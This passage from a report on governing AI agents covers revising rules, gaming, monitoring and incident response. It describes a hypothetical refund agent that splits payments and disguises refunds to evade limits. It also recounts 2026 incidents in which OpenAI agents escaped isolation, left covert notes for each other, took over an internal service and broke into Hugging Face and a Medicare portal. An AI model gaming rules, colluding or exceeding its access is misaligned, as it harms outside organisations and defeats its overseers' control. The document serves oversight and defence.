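However, having many provisional rules can overload reviewers, who then check less carefully. Fifty rules that each match twice a week would produce 100 reviews a week. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling agents in large companies, warns that teams may even bypass review. It recommends tracking the share of needless reviews, the waiting time and the load on each reviewer. Each provisional rule also needs an end date by which someone makes it permanent, changes it or drops it.

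### From replay to full release

The easiest way to test a revised rule is *replay*. A program runs the old and new versions on past logs, and staff read every case where the two give different results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the limits of replay for rules that assign work to coding agents. A log omits tasks that people diverted or rejected before they reached the queue, and it can't show how a live rule would change later requests.

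The next step is to run the new rule alongside the old one on live traffic, a method often called *shadow mode*. The system logs what the new rule would have decided but enforces only the old one. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber uses shadow mode for a guardrail on customer-facing agents. The team uses it to find legitimate requests that the first draft didn't allow for, then adds them to the list of permitted requests.

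If version 2 ran silently for two weeks, the refund agent would make about 90 second payments in that time. Version 2 should give a different result from version 1 on the 40 that complete a split, and the same result on the 50 honest ones. Even if it did, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful stops would be 5.7%. The shop would also pay out the 40 splits during the test, losing up to €7,000. Sending those payments to staff instead would cost €320. Silent running is therefore best for rules that might stop a lot of honest work and for rules that loosen a limit. A tighter rule that staff can easily check may as well start with staff review.

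A rule that depends on a running total can also take effect more abruptly than expected. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a gateway for a company's AI traffic, notes that a new usage limit counts what users have already consumed in the current period, so it can block them immediately. Likewise, an order with a €175 refund from March will already be close to its limit on the first day of version 2.

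In a *limited release*, the new rule controls a small share of the work. The shop should assign whole orders to one version or the other, so that the two halves of a split don't fall under different rules. A 5% share would include only about two second payments a week, too few to learn much from, so the shop needs a larger share or a longer trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires that nobody change the new rule during the trial, that the team decide in advance what result would end it, and that someone have the authority to stop it. According to the paper, a silent run or human approval of each action may be safer than a live trial when an agent can change records.

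In case the trial goes badly, the shop should prepare a safe fallback, such as sending all second payments to staff. Going back to version 1 would allow split refunds again. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends republishing the old text under a new version number and cancelling any permissions that agents received under the faulty version. Restoring the old number could make cancelled permissions valid again. The rollback plan also has to specify who will recover money that the agent has already paid out and apologise to customers it refused.

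Someone also has to approve the release. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, September 2026) sets out a proposal for banks, called ARIA, that combines most of these steps. The bank turns incidents, near misses, regulators' comments and simulated attacks into proposed amendments, then tests different versions offline, by replay or in an isolated environment. It adopts a version only with supporting evidence, regression checks, a rollback plan and the owner's approval. The team that owns the rule does the work, a risk committee is accountable for the result, and internal audit checks the process without taking part in it.

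The three researchers work at Santander's AI lab, but they present ARIA as a research proposal and don't claim that the bank uses it. Their two simulations test other parts of the design. They propose testing the change process by measuring whether amendments reduce future violations without breaking earlier scenarios or making the rules too complex. Until someone runs that test, the sequence is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence that it works better than a simpler one.

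### Corrupted feedback

An evidence gate is most useful when some of the feedback is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, LiSA scored 0.962 with its gate and 0.959 without it when every label was correct. When 20% of labels were flipped, it scored 0.917 with the gate and 0.854 without it. A gate that used only the share of confirming cases, not their number, scored 0.883.

Wrong labels can also make the gate deactivate good rules. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule will seem to be wrong 10% of the time. Given enough cases, its estimated error will settle above VEPA's 5% limit, and the gate will deactivate it. VEPA's F1 of 0.81 with flipped labels doesn't reflect the loss of these rules, because it counts only events that active rules decided. A business with unreliable labels has to clean them up or accept a higher limit.

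Fraudsters file false complaints deliberately, so the resulting errors aren't random. Suppose the shop uses the stricter gate, and a rule against split refunds has just become active with 28 confirmations. One false complaint about a wrongful refusal would deactivate the rule until 16 more confirmations came in. Complaints from honest customers also make deactivation more likely. The shop should treat a complaint as a reason to investigate and count only what staff find.

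An agent's own records are not a safe basis for relaxing a rule. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that success rates or incident records from an agent's own session may help in judging its reliability, but a claim about security also needs outside evidence, such as an independent audit or a test that the agent can't run on itself. For an agent that handles refunds, outside evidence would include chargebacks and staff investigations, but not high ratings from customers who got their money back.

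### Letting software tighten rules but not loosen them

One response to manipulated feedback is to let software tighten rules by itself but require a person to approve any loosening. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, turn this into a test that a program can run. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that rule set $P$ allows, the software may replace $P$ with $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

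A solver checks whether $P'$ allows any call that $P$ doesn't. If so, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also tightens the rules elsewhere. Progent revises its rules during a single task, but the same test works for permanent revisions. Version 2 of the refund rule adds earlier refunds to the amount it compares with the limit, so it should count as tighter than version 1 as long as the running total is never negative. If a correction left the total at −€50, version 2 would allow a €250 payment that version 1 refused. A solver would find that case, which a person might easily miss.

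On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of Progent's updates needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers assumed a user who approved every expansion, so the result doesn't measure how much protection a careful approver adds.

*The AAM/5C Model* applies the same principle to a whole organisation. Raising a limit requires a proposal and two signatures in advance. One person can lower a limit with immediate effect, with notice given afterwards, because according to the paper a refusal creates no new security risk. RiskGate's Autopilot also tightens but never loosens.

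The principle prevents improper payments better than it prevents disruptions to service. False complaints can't open a new way to get paid unless someone approves it, but a competitor who reports a supplier's honest invoices as fraudulent could still trigger an automatic block. Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for instance when an agent's job is to freeze stolen bank cards.

Restrictions also accumulate. Suppose the software adds one rule a week, and each rule wrongly stops 2 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests. Each rule costs only €16 a week in staff time, so no single rule seems worth removing. After a year, if the rules' errors are independent, the rules together wrongly stop about 10% of requests and cost nearly €800 a week.

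Expiry dates limit the damage, but a restriction that expires loosens the rules, and a patient attacker can wait for that. The shop could set automatic restrictions to lapse after 30 days unless someone renews them, and exempt those that guard against severe harm. It would then have to check the exempt ones by hand from time to time.

VEPA doesn't follow this principle. In the experiments, its allow rules needed no more evidence than its refuse rules, and a patch could delete a refusal without anyone's approval. The shop could keep VEPA's verifier and gate but require the head of customer service to approve every new allow rule and every change that removes or weakens a refusal. Where a refusal only sends a request to staff, as it does at the shop, the extra delay is worth accepting to stop fraudsters from changing the rules through complaints.

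## When agents adapt to the rules themselves

Version 2 of the refund rule, in force from 12 April, stops the agent from splitting refunds. If the agent still gets high ratings for refunds, it may learn another way around the rule. For example, it might record half of a €350 refund as a goodwill credit, if it has a tool for that.

When an agent adapts to a rule, the rule itself causes the change, so each revision also alters the behaviour that the shop will measure next month. Ordinary drift has other causes. For example, a vendor's update can change the share of requests that the agent pays, whether the limit is €200 or €300. To tell the two apart, the shop can apply a €200 limit to a random half of orders and a €180 limit to the rest. If payments pile up just below €200 in the first half and just below €180 in the second, the limit is the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the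 Future* (2024) deals with detecting this kind of self-caused drift in data streams.

### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the finding that pupils tend to do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would no longer predict how well their children do at school.

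Hardt and colleagues describe such situations as a game. A player called the Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives $+1$ for "accept" and $-1$ for "reject". The other player, the Contestant, sees the classifier and can change their features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The Contestant's best choice is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \; f(y) - c(x,y)$$

A Contestant gains 2 when its classification changes from $-1$ to $+1$, so a rejected Contestant changes its features only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decision about the changed features to match the correct label for the original ones.

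The Jury can therefore allow for gaming in advance. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs €10, and a family would spend up to €2,000 to get its child in (illustrative figures). A family can then add up to 200 books, so the school should require 300. Only families that started with at least 100 can reach that number. But a family with 100 books has to buy 200 that it doesn't need. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) cites earlier work that calls the effort required of qualified people a "social burden".

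The calculation is simple because the cost depends only on where the family starts and ends. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier for a broad class of such costs, which they call separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) finds the assumption of separability unrealistic, because it means that for any two sets of features, changing one into the other must be free in at least one direction. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable.

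The refund agent can avoid an escalation by splitting a refund, which takes only one extra payment call. Version 2 is harder to game because it measures the order's total, which the agent can lower only by paying the customer less or by moving money outside the count, as with the goodwill credit. A rule's author can ask in advance how easily an agent could change the measured number without changing what the rule is meant to control.

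### Revising the same threshold repeatedly

Hardt's Jury chooses one rule and knows the costs of gaming it. Most organisations know less, so they look at recent data, revise the rule and look again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens if they keep doing this. Their word *performative* describes a prediction that changes what it predicts, such as a bank's forecast of default that leads to a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. Suppose $k_t$ is the current rule, and $L(k \mid k_t)$ is the average loss (the cost of wrong decisions) that a rule $k$ would have had on the cases that came up under $k_t$. The next rule is the one with the smallest loss on those cases:

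$$k_{t+1} = \arg\min_k L(k \mid k_t)$$

Both the formula and a replay of old logs assume that last month's cases would have been the same under any rule.

Suppose the shop's staff review all refunds above a certain amount, and each month the shop sets that limit to whatever would have worked best the month before. After a month with a high limit, the log contains many bad refunds just below it, so a lower limit would have worked better. After a month with a low limit, few bad refunds got through, so a higher limit would have worked better. Assume that both agents below would settle at €160, and that each month the limit misses €160 in the opposite direction from the month before, by 0.5 times as much with one agent and 1.25 times as much with the other.

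| Month | Limit if the agent reacts weakly (0.5) | Limit if the agent reacts strongly (1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200 | €200 |
| 2 | €140 | €110 |
| 3 | €170 | €223 |
| 4 | €155 | €82 |
| 5 | €163 | €258 |

Staff follow the same sensible-looking procedure in both columns, but in the second, every revision makes things worse. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated revision settles if the sensitivity of behaviour to the rule, $\varepsilon$, is below $\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe how sharply the loss curves. For squared error that ratio is 1, so a sensitivity of 0.5 is safe but 1.25 isn't. They also ran simulations with real credit data, but had to model how applicants would react.

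Rules that are either on or off cause trouble even in simple cases. Suppose the agent splits refunds whenever the strictness of a rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below one half, and never otherwise. Under the strict rule, staff see no splits, conclude that they don't need the rule and drop it. The splits come back, and staff restore it. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which the revised value alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Because a successful rule prevents the violations that would show it is needed, an organisation that removes rules for lack of recent violations can get into this cycle.

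In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that randomising between several rules avoids the difficulty, however people or agents react. They prove that if an algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, a random mixture of the rules it produces becomes stable. In the example, a stable mixture switches between a strictness just below one half and one just above it. Switching between 0 and 1 would not be stable, because a constant strictness of one half would have had a lower loss on the same data.

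A rule is stable when the data give no further reason to revise it, but another rule may still have a smaller error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. If the original bias and the strength of the feedback are both 0.2, repeated revision settles at 0.25, although 0.33 would give the smallest error. The original theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same behaviour, which is wrong for an agent with a memory. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response also depend on the population's current state, and find conditions under which repeated revision still converges.

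### He's simulation of firms that learn

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, June 2026) uses a simulation to test whether turning rules into code makes them easier to game. Each run has 80 firms and lasts 240 periods, and each of five regulatory regimes is run 30 times with different random seeds. In every period a firm chooses one of seven strategies, from doing more than the rules require to openly breaking them. It keeps a table of how profitable each strategy has been in similar circumstances, and sometimes copies successful competitors. The firms learn to game the rules by trial and error, without a model of the regulator. Kaptein and colleagues were reassured that current agents don't model their governance, but this result suggests that agents could game rules without doing so.

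A firm complies if its risk $r_i$ is no higher than the legal limit $\theta$. He counts the share of firms that comply by only a small margin $\epsilon$, set at 0.045:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{0 \le \theta - r_i \le \epsilon\}$$

He calculates this share twice, once from the firms' actual conduct and once from the signal that the regulator measures. The distinction matters because coded rules also make measurement more precise, and with more precise measurement, more firms will appear to be just inside the limit even if none of them has moved. An earlier version of He's model had this flaw.

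The table shows averages over the last 30% of each run. Harm is an index without a real-world unit, and churn measures how much the regulator keeps changing its rules.

| Regime | Conduct near the limit | Signal near the limit | Harm to consumers | Firms breaking the rule | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rules, never updated | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Computable rules, never updated | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 | 0 |
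| Computable rules, ordinary updating | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| Computable rules, learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 | 3.111 |
| Computable rules, anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 | 0.200 |

When the rules became computable, the share of firms near the limit rose by 0.044 when measured by their conduct and by 0.122 when measured by the signal. A regulator who could see only the signal would have thought the change was nearly three times as large as it was. In a separate test, He made the signal more precise and changed nothing else. The share near the limit then reached 0.370 in the signal and was 0.376 in conduct, so better measurement explains much of the apparent clustering but little of the real change in conduct.

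Under ordinary updating, the regulator changes the limit and the audit rate when harm or clustering rises. This reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on conduct near the limit, because many firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator did better on both measures and had the fewest violations, but it changed its rules about thirteen times as much as the ordinary regulator. He suggests the learning regulator may not have trained for long enough, and notes that its objective didn't fully capture the value of stable rules or of being able to contest them.

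Ambiguous rules, in the first row, caused the least harm, and the best computable design only came close. This may reflect the model's design more than the merits of ambiguity. In the model, computable rules also let firms adjust faster, copy each other more and do more damage through loopholes, so part of the rise in harm follows from the assumptions. The harm index also counts only harm to consumers, so it leaves out the burden on honest firms that have to guess what the law requires.

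All the data are synthetic, and He chose the cost, harm and speed of each strategy instead of estimating them from a real industry. The statistical tests therefore show only that the results don't depend on the random seed. The study also models firms, many of which break the rule outright because the regulator rarely catches them. The refund agent can't do that because its guardrail checks every payment, so its main remaining option is to game the rule.

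### What outcome checks and random audits contribute

He's anti-gaming design adds two things to ordinary updating. An *outcome check* starts an intervention when a firm's conduct appears to be causing harm, whether or not the firm has broken a rule. The harm signal is noisy and partly delayed. *Randomised audits* make it harder to predict which firms near the limit the regulator will inspect, without changing the expected number of audits. To test how much each addition contributes, He removed one at a time and repeated the simulation with 12 seeds.

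| Design | Conduct near the limit | Harm | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anti-gaming design | 0.383 | 0.177 | 12% |
| Without the outcome check | 0.397 | 0.197 | 12% |
| Without randomised audits | 0.389 | 0.179 | 12% |
| Ordinary updating with more audits | 0.408 | 0.196 | 16% |

Most of the benefit came from the outcome check. Removing it raised harm by 0.020, compared with 0.002 for removing the randomisation. Increasing audits by a third without either addition did about as badly as removing the outcome check. However, the design more than doubled the share of cases in which the regulator intervened, from 0.041 under static computable rules to 0.098. Someone has to handle the extra cases even if the audit budget is unchanged. The share of firms choosing the loophole strategy also rose slightly, from 0.114 to 0.126.

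Random audits deter little by themselves. Suppose a trick gains 1 each time it goes unnoticed and an audit always catches it. With a 12% chance of an audit, the trick stops being worthwhile only if the penalty for getting caught is more than 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3 times the gain. A firm can pay a fine of that size, but a penalty affects an AI agent only if it reaches the feedback the agent learns from. If the shop's staff find a split refund and only recover the money, the agent's memory still records a satisfied customer and a high rating. Random audits still help staff find split refunds, even if they don't deter the agent.

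An outcome check for the refund agent could total what each customer receives over three months, including goodwill credits, and send unusual cases to staff. It would catch the five €190 refunds that version 2 allows, and a split recorded in two ways. But it works only where the shop can observe the harm, and He found the same condition in the simulation. A fixed total also becomes a target once the agent learns it, so staff shouldn't treat it as permanent.

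There is less evidence on penalties for AI agents themselves. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019), simulated agents shared a resource, and at least 80% of them followed the rules. A detector identified the rule-breakers. The other agents lost reward in proportion to what the rule-breakers earned, so they learned to boycott the rule-breakers. In one test with ten agents, this made following the rules the better choice for the two that were free to break them. The method needs a reliable detector, agents that can see what the others take, and a law-abiding majority, which a shop with a single agent lacks.

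### Regulators that learn, and why they should wait

The learning regulator in He's simulation belongs to a line of work that began with tax policy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained simulated workers and a government together. The workers learned to earn as much as they could after tax, and the government learned which taxes gave the best results once the workers had adapted. The researchers call this two-level learning highly unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. An earlier paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the baseline policies, even though the workers had learned to game the taxes.

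Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing games*, give a simple version in which a citizen sells data to a company and each can cooperate or cheat. They get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 6 and the victim gets 0. A regulator takes a share $x$ of everyone's earnings and divides the money equally, so a lone cheater ends up with $6 - 3x$ and the victim with $3x$. When $x$ is above one third, the lone cheater earns less than 5 and the victim earns more than 1, so each side does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

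The regulator has to discover this by experience, in two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the citizen and the company play under the current tax and adjust their strategies after every round.
2. In the outer loop, the regulator adjusts the tax every 50 rounds, based on how well the two have done on average.

After 1,000 rounds, both sides were cheating under a regulator that could choose among four tax rates, including 50%. A regulator that could set any rate up to 50% reached an average of about 3 out of 5. Both regulators could have chosen a sufficient rate, but neither achieved full cooperation. In another experiment, the regulator also paid a bonus for mutual cooperation during the first 500 rounds. When the bonus was large enough, cooperation continued after the payments stopped, but only if the tax was also in place.

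Gallego and colleagues made the regulator wait 50 rounds so that the players could adapt and the system could stabilise. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much waiting helps in a simulated economy where language models play both the workers and the government. The government could change taxes only at the end of a tax year, and the researchers varied the length of the year.

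| Steps in a tax year | Steps in the whole run | Tax years in the run | Share of the best achievable welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | about 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | about 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | about 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | about 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | about 23 | 90.0% |

The workers needed about 120 steps to finish reacting to a new tax. When a year lasted 8 steps, the government judged each tax while the workers were still adjusting to it. More chances to revise can't explain the improvement, because the run with the longest years had the fewest revisions and still tied for the best result. The exact figures may not hold for other models, since all the workers ran on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

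Updating rules faster can sometimes be better, however. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the relative speed of the two sides determines which one leads and which one responds. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers tailor their emails to it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how the filter will change. In one standard type of classification problem, both sides do better when the rule-maker is faster. But a fast rule-maker can be manipulated in a different way. Some ride-share drivers have logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on. An agent could do something similar to a rule set that reacts quickly, for example by submitting a run of harmless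 cases so that a limit looks too strict and is loosened.

The shop can still impose an emergency restriction on the day it finds a new trick. But it should wait until the agent's weekly figures stop changing before it rewrites the permanent rule again, because a revision made while the agent is still adapting may target behaviour that is already disappearing. Waiting does extend the policy lag for any trick that the restriction misses.

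The newest systems come closer to governing AI agents but are still modest. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a language model reads what the other agents have seen and may add rules to their instructions or change how many rounds they have to communicate. The researchers call the approach "fairly bare-bone", and it can't yet change the agents' rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats a warning that models trained to imitate human responses are unreliable against opponents who expect someone to model them. This applies to any rule-maker who tests revisions on simulated subjects.

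### Published rules or secret thresholds?

If agents learn from rules, the shop might want to keep its thresholds secret. He's results for ambiguous rules seem to support secrecy, as does some of the theory. *Learning to Lead* (2025) points out that when a decision-maker announces how it will respond to each possible report, the other side effectively controls the decision because it can choose what to report.

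An agent that can test a secret threshold repeatedly will soon find it. If it can choose the size of its payments, it can find a limit between €0 and €500, to the nearest euro, in nine attempts by halving the range each time. An agent that never experiments will still learn the limit from its ordinary requests. If it makes 1,000 requests a week, spread evenly over that range, the largest payment that went through and the smallest that didn't will be about a euro apart on average after one week. Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a robust solution because outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions, or somebody leaks it. *DIML* (2026) proposes a method for reconstructing unknown rules from a record of how several agents behaved while they learned. Auditors could use it to uncover an organisation's hidden rules, and so could anyone who wanted to get around them.

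Secrecy also does the most harm to people who aren't gaming the rules. A customer who doesn't know the refund limit can't tell whether the shop applied it correctly, and has little basis for a complaint. Staff who don't know the limit have trouble explaining a refusal. Hardt and colleagues note that regulation sometimes requires transparency, but they leave open the possibility that some classifiers work well only when kept secret. That seems more plausible for a fraud detector that looks for signs of deception than for a spending limit.

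He's answer is to keep the substantive rule public and randomise inspections, so that everybody knows what the rule allows but not which cases the regulator will check. In He's view, an outcome check should normally lead to a review or a closer audit, not automatic liability, and whoever triggers one should get notice, reasons, a record of the decision and a way to contest it. He proposes this for regulators and firms and didn't test the procedural safeguards in the simulation, but the approach suits the shop well because it withholds only information that honest customers don't need.

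The shop can even publish the probability that staff will inspect a payment of a given size. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* analyses classifiers that give each case a published probability instead of a yes or no. If staff inspect every payment above €150, an agent can avoid inspection by cutting a payment from €151 to €149. If the chance of inspection rises evenly from 0% at €100 to 100% at €200, the same cut lowers it only from 51% to 49%. Even an agent that knows the exact schedule gains almost nothing from a small cut. It can still gain from a large one, so the shop needs to keep the limit on the order's total.

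When the guardrail refuses a payment, it can still name the broken rule without revealing how close the payment came to triggering an inspection. The random draw must happen outside the agent's reach and must not depend on anything the agent can see. If the shop inspected every order whose number ended in 7, for example, the agent could learn to split refunds only on other orders.

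## How long revision takes, in companies and in law

Even a rule that agents find hard to game protects nobody until it is in force. The refund agent first split a payment on 1 March, and the limit on an order's total took effect on 12 April, so the policy lag was 42 days. In that time the shop had to notice the splits (*detection*), work out which rule had failed and why (*diagnosis*), choose and approve a revision (*decision*), and put it into operation (*entry into force*):

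$$L = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{diagnosis}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{entry}}$$

As an illustration, the four parts might have taken 24, 5, 7 and 6 days. Detection took longest because it depended on chance. If each weekly sample has a 40% chance of revealing a split, the shop waits two and a half weeks on average to find one, and 13% of the time it finds nothing in the first four weeks. An evidence gate would make the decision take longer, by months if relevant cases are rare.

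The harm done in the meantime depends on how often the agent uses the strategy. At a steady rate of three harmful attempts a week, there would be 36 over 12 weeks. A steady rate is an optimistic assumption if the agent remembers what worked or other agents copy it. If attempts start at three a week and grow by 20% a week, the total is about 119, with 41 in the last two weeks. Shortening any of the four stages by two weeks would then prevent about a third of the attempts, compared with a sixth at a steady rate.

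An emergency restriction can end the harm long before the permanent rule is ready. If the company blocks the strategy after five weeks, it faces 15 attempts at the steady rate and loses only some work during the other seven weeks of revision. It therefore helps to measure how long an organisation takes to contain a harm separately from how long it takes to change the rule.

### The Hugging Face incident

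In summer 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got out of their isolated environment to look for solutions to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and the company's later announcements.

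| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for help, although the runs should be isolated | First use |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and the notes | Detection |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop | Decision to continue |
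| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repair it and resume the tests | Partial repair |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Harm to an outsider |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It tells Hugging Face and stops the test | Diagnosis and containment |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved | Containment |
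| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new requirements | Decision |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its reports, and so do the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research | Disclosure |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run under the new requirements | Entry into force |

Most of the delay came between detection and diagnosis. An internal team saw the forbidden internet access at about the time it began, and on 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were passing each other messages. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI took 55 days to get from the first observation to the diagnosis on 20 July, then stopped the test almost at once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to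 act on them. OpenAI's blog post says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says "could have".

The early July repair also had the weakness of an overly narrow rule, because it dealt with particular flaws but left in place the assumption that agents in separate runs couldn't work together. Staff closed the routes they knew the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board.

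OpenAI announced new requirements on 18 August, 84 days (12 weeks) after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. This is only an approximate measure of policy lag, because some requirements took effect before the announcement and others were still reaching individual research projects in late August. The pause had a second cause. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that took no part in the attack. It is therefore impossible to tell from the dates how quickly OpenAI would have changed its rules without Astra.

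### Deciding before the alarm goes off

The most useful new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the test would continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for the monitoring system to issue an alert after it finds suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, about an hour after the system first found it.

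OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and each false alarm that staff can't resolve within half an hour interrupts research.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The replay makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising that kind of behaviour.

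A live case from September is better evidence. A research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates the incident to 20 September and reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives the date as 2 September, but also reports that training resumed on 1 October, which fits an 11-day halt only if the incident happened on the 20th.

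Detection time fell from weeks to minutes, at least in this one case, but the agents' isolation had failed again a month after OpenAI tightened it. Before training resumed, OpenAI barred internet access for it altogether, just over four months after agents first got online without permission. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. Stopping a model is now the quickest part of the process, but working out which rule to change is still slow.

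### The Medicare portal and late notice

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives the same figure for the delay.

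| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face | 32 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its reports on that attack | 69 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 |

These dates don't show how much of the delay was spent detecting the access. Singh reports that OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity after the attack on Hugging Face, and that by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. If the review uncovered the Medicare access shortly before 10 September, better monitoring would have helped most. If staff had known about it since July, the remedy would be a deadline for telling the people affected.

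Either way, until the Australian government knew of the access, it could not search its own records for what the agent had done or judge whether its rules for the portal needed changing. At the illustrative rate of three attempts a week, an organisation that relies on the developer to notify it would face 36 attempts before it could begin its own diagnosis.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, so it didn't have to wait. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI named its own models five days later. Other developers have had long delays too. TechRadar reports that a false tip sent to Philadelphia police by a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach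 by its Gemini model. The article therefore recommends that organisations monitor agents through the logs of the systems they act on, and keep those logs out of the agents' reach. Mitiga has a commercial interest in that advice, but the contrast between Hugging Face and Medicare supports it.

### What the federal practices of October 2026 ask

On 16 October three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST, the federal standards institute, developed it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means artificial intelligence in general. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term instead, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

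The document contains ten practices in five stages. The table is based on the summaries in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and adds the part of the policy lag that each stage could shorten.

| Stage | What the agencies ask for | What it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Minimal access, a strict list of permitted network destinations, drills and outside auditors. Work starts or resumes only when senior leaders accept the risk | Decision |
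| Detect | Defined boundaries for each agent, decoys that reveal access beyond them, and simulated attacks on the monitors | Detection |
| Respond | Shutdown policies for unintended activity and for failures of controls or monitors. Staff preserve the model and its environment for investigators | Decision and diagnosis |
| Recover | Checks that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart | Safe entry into force |
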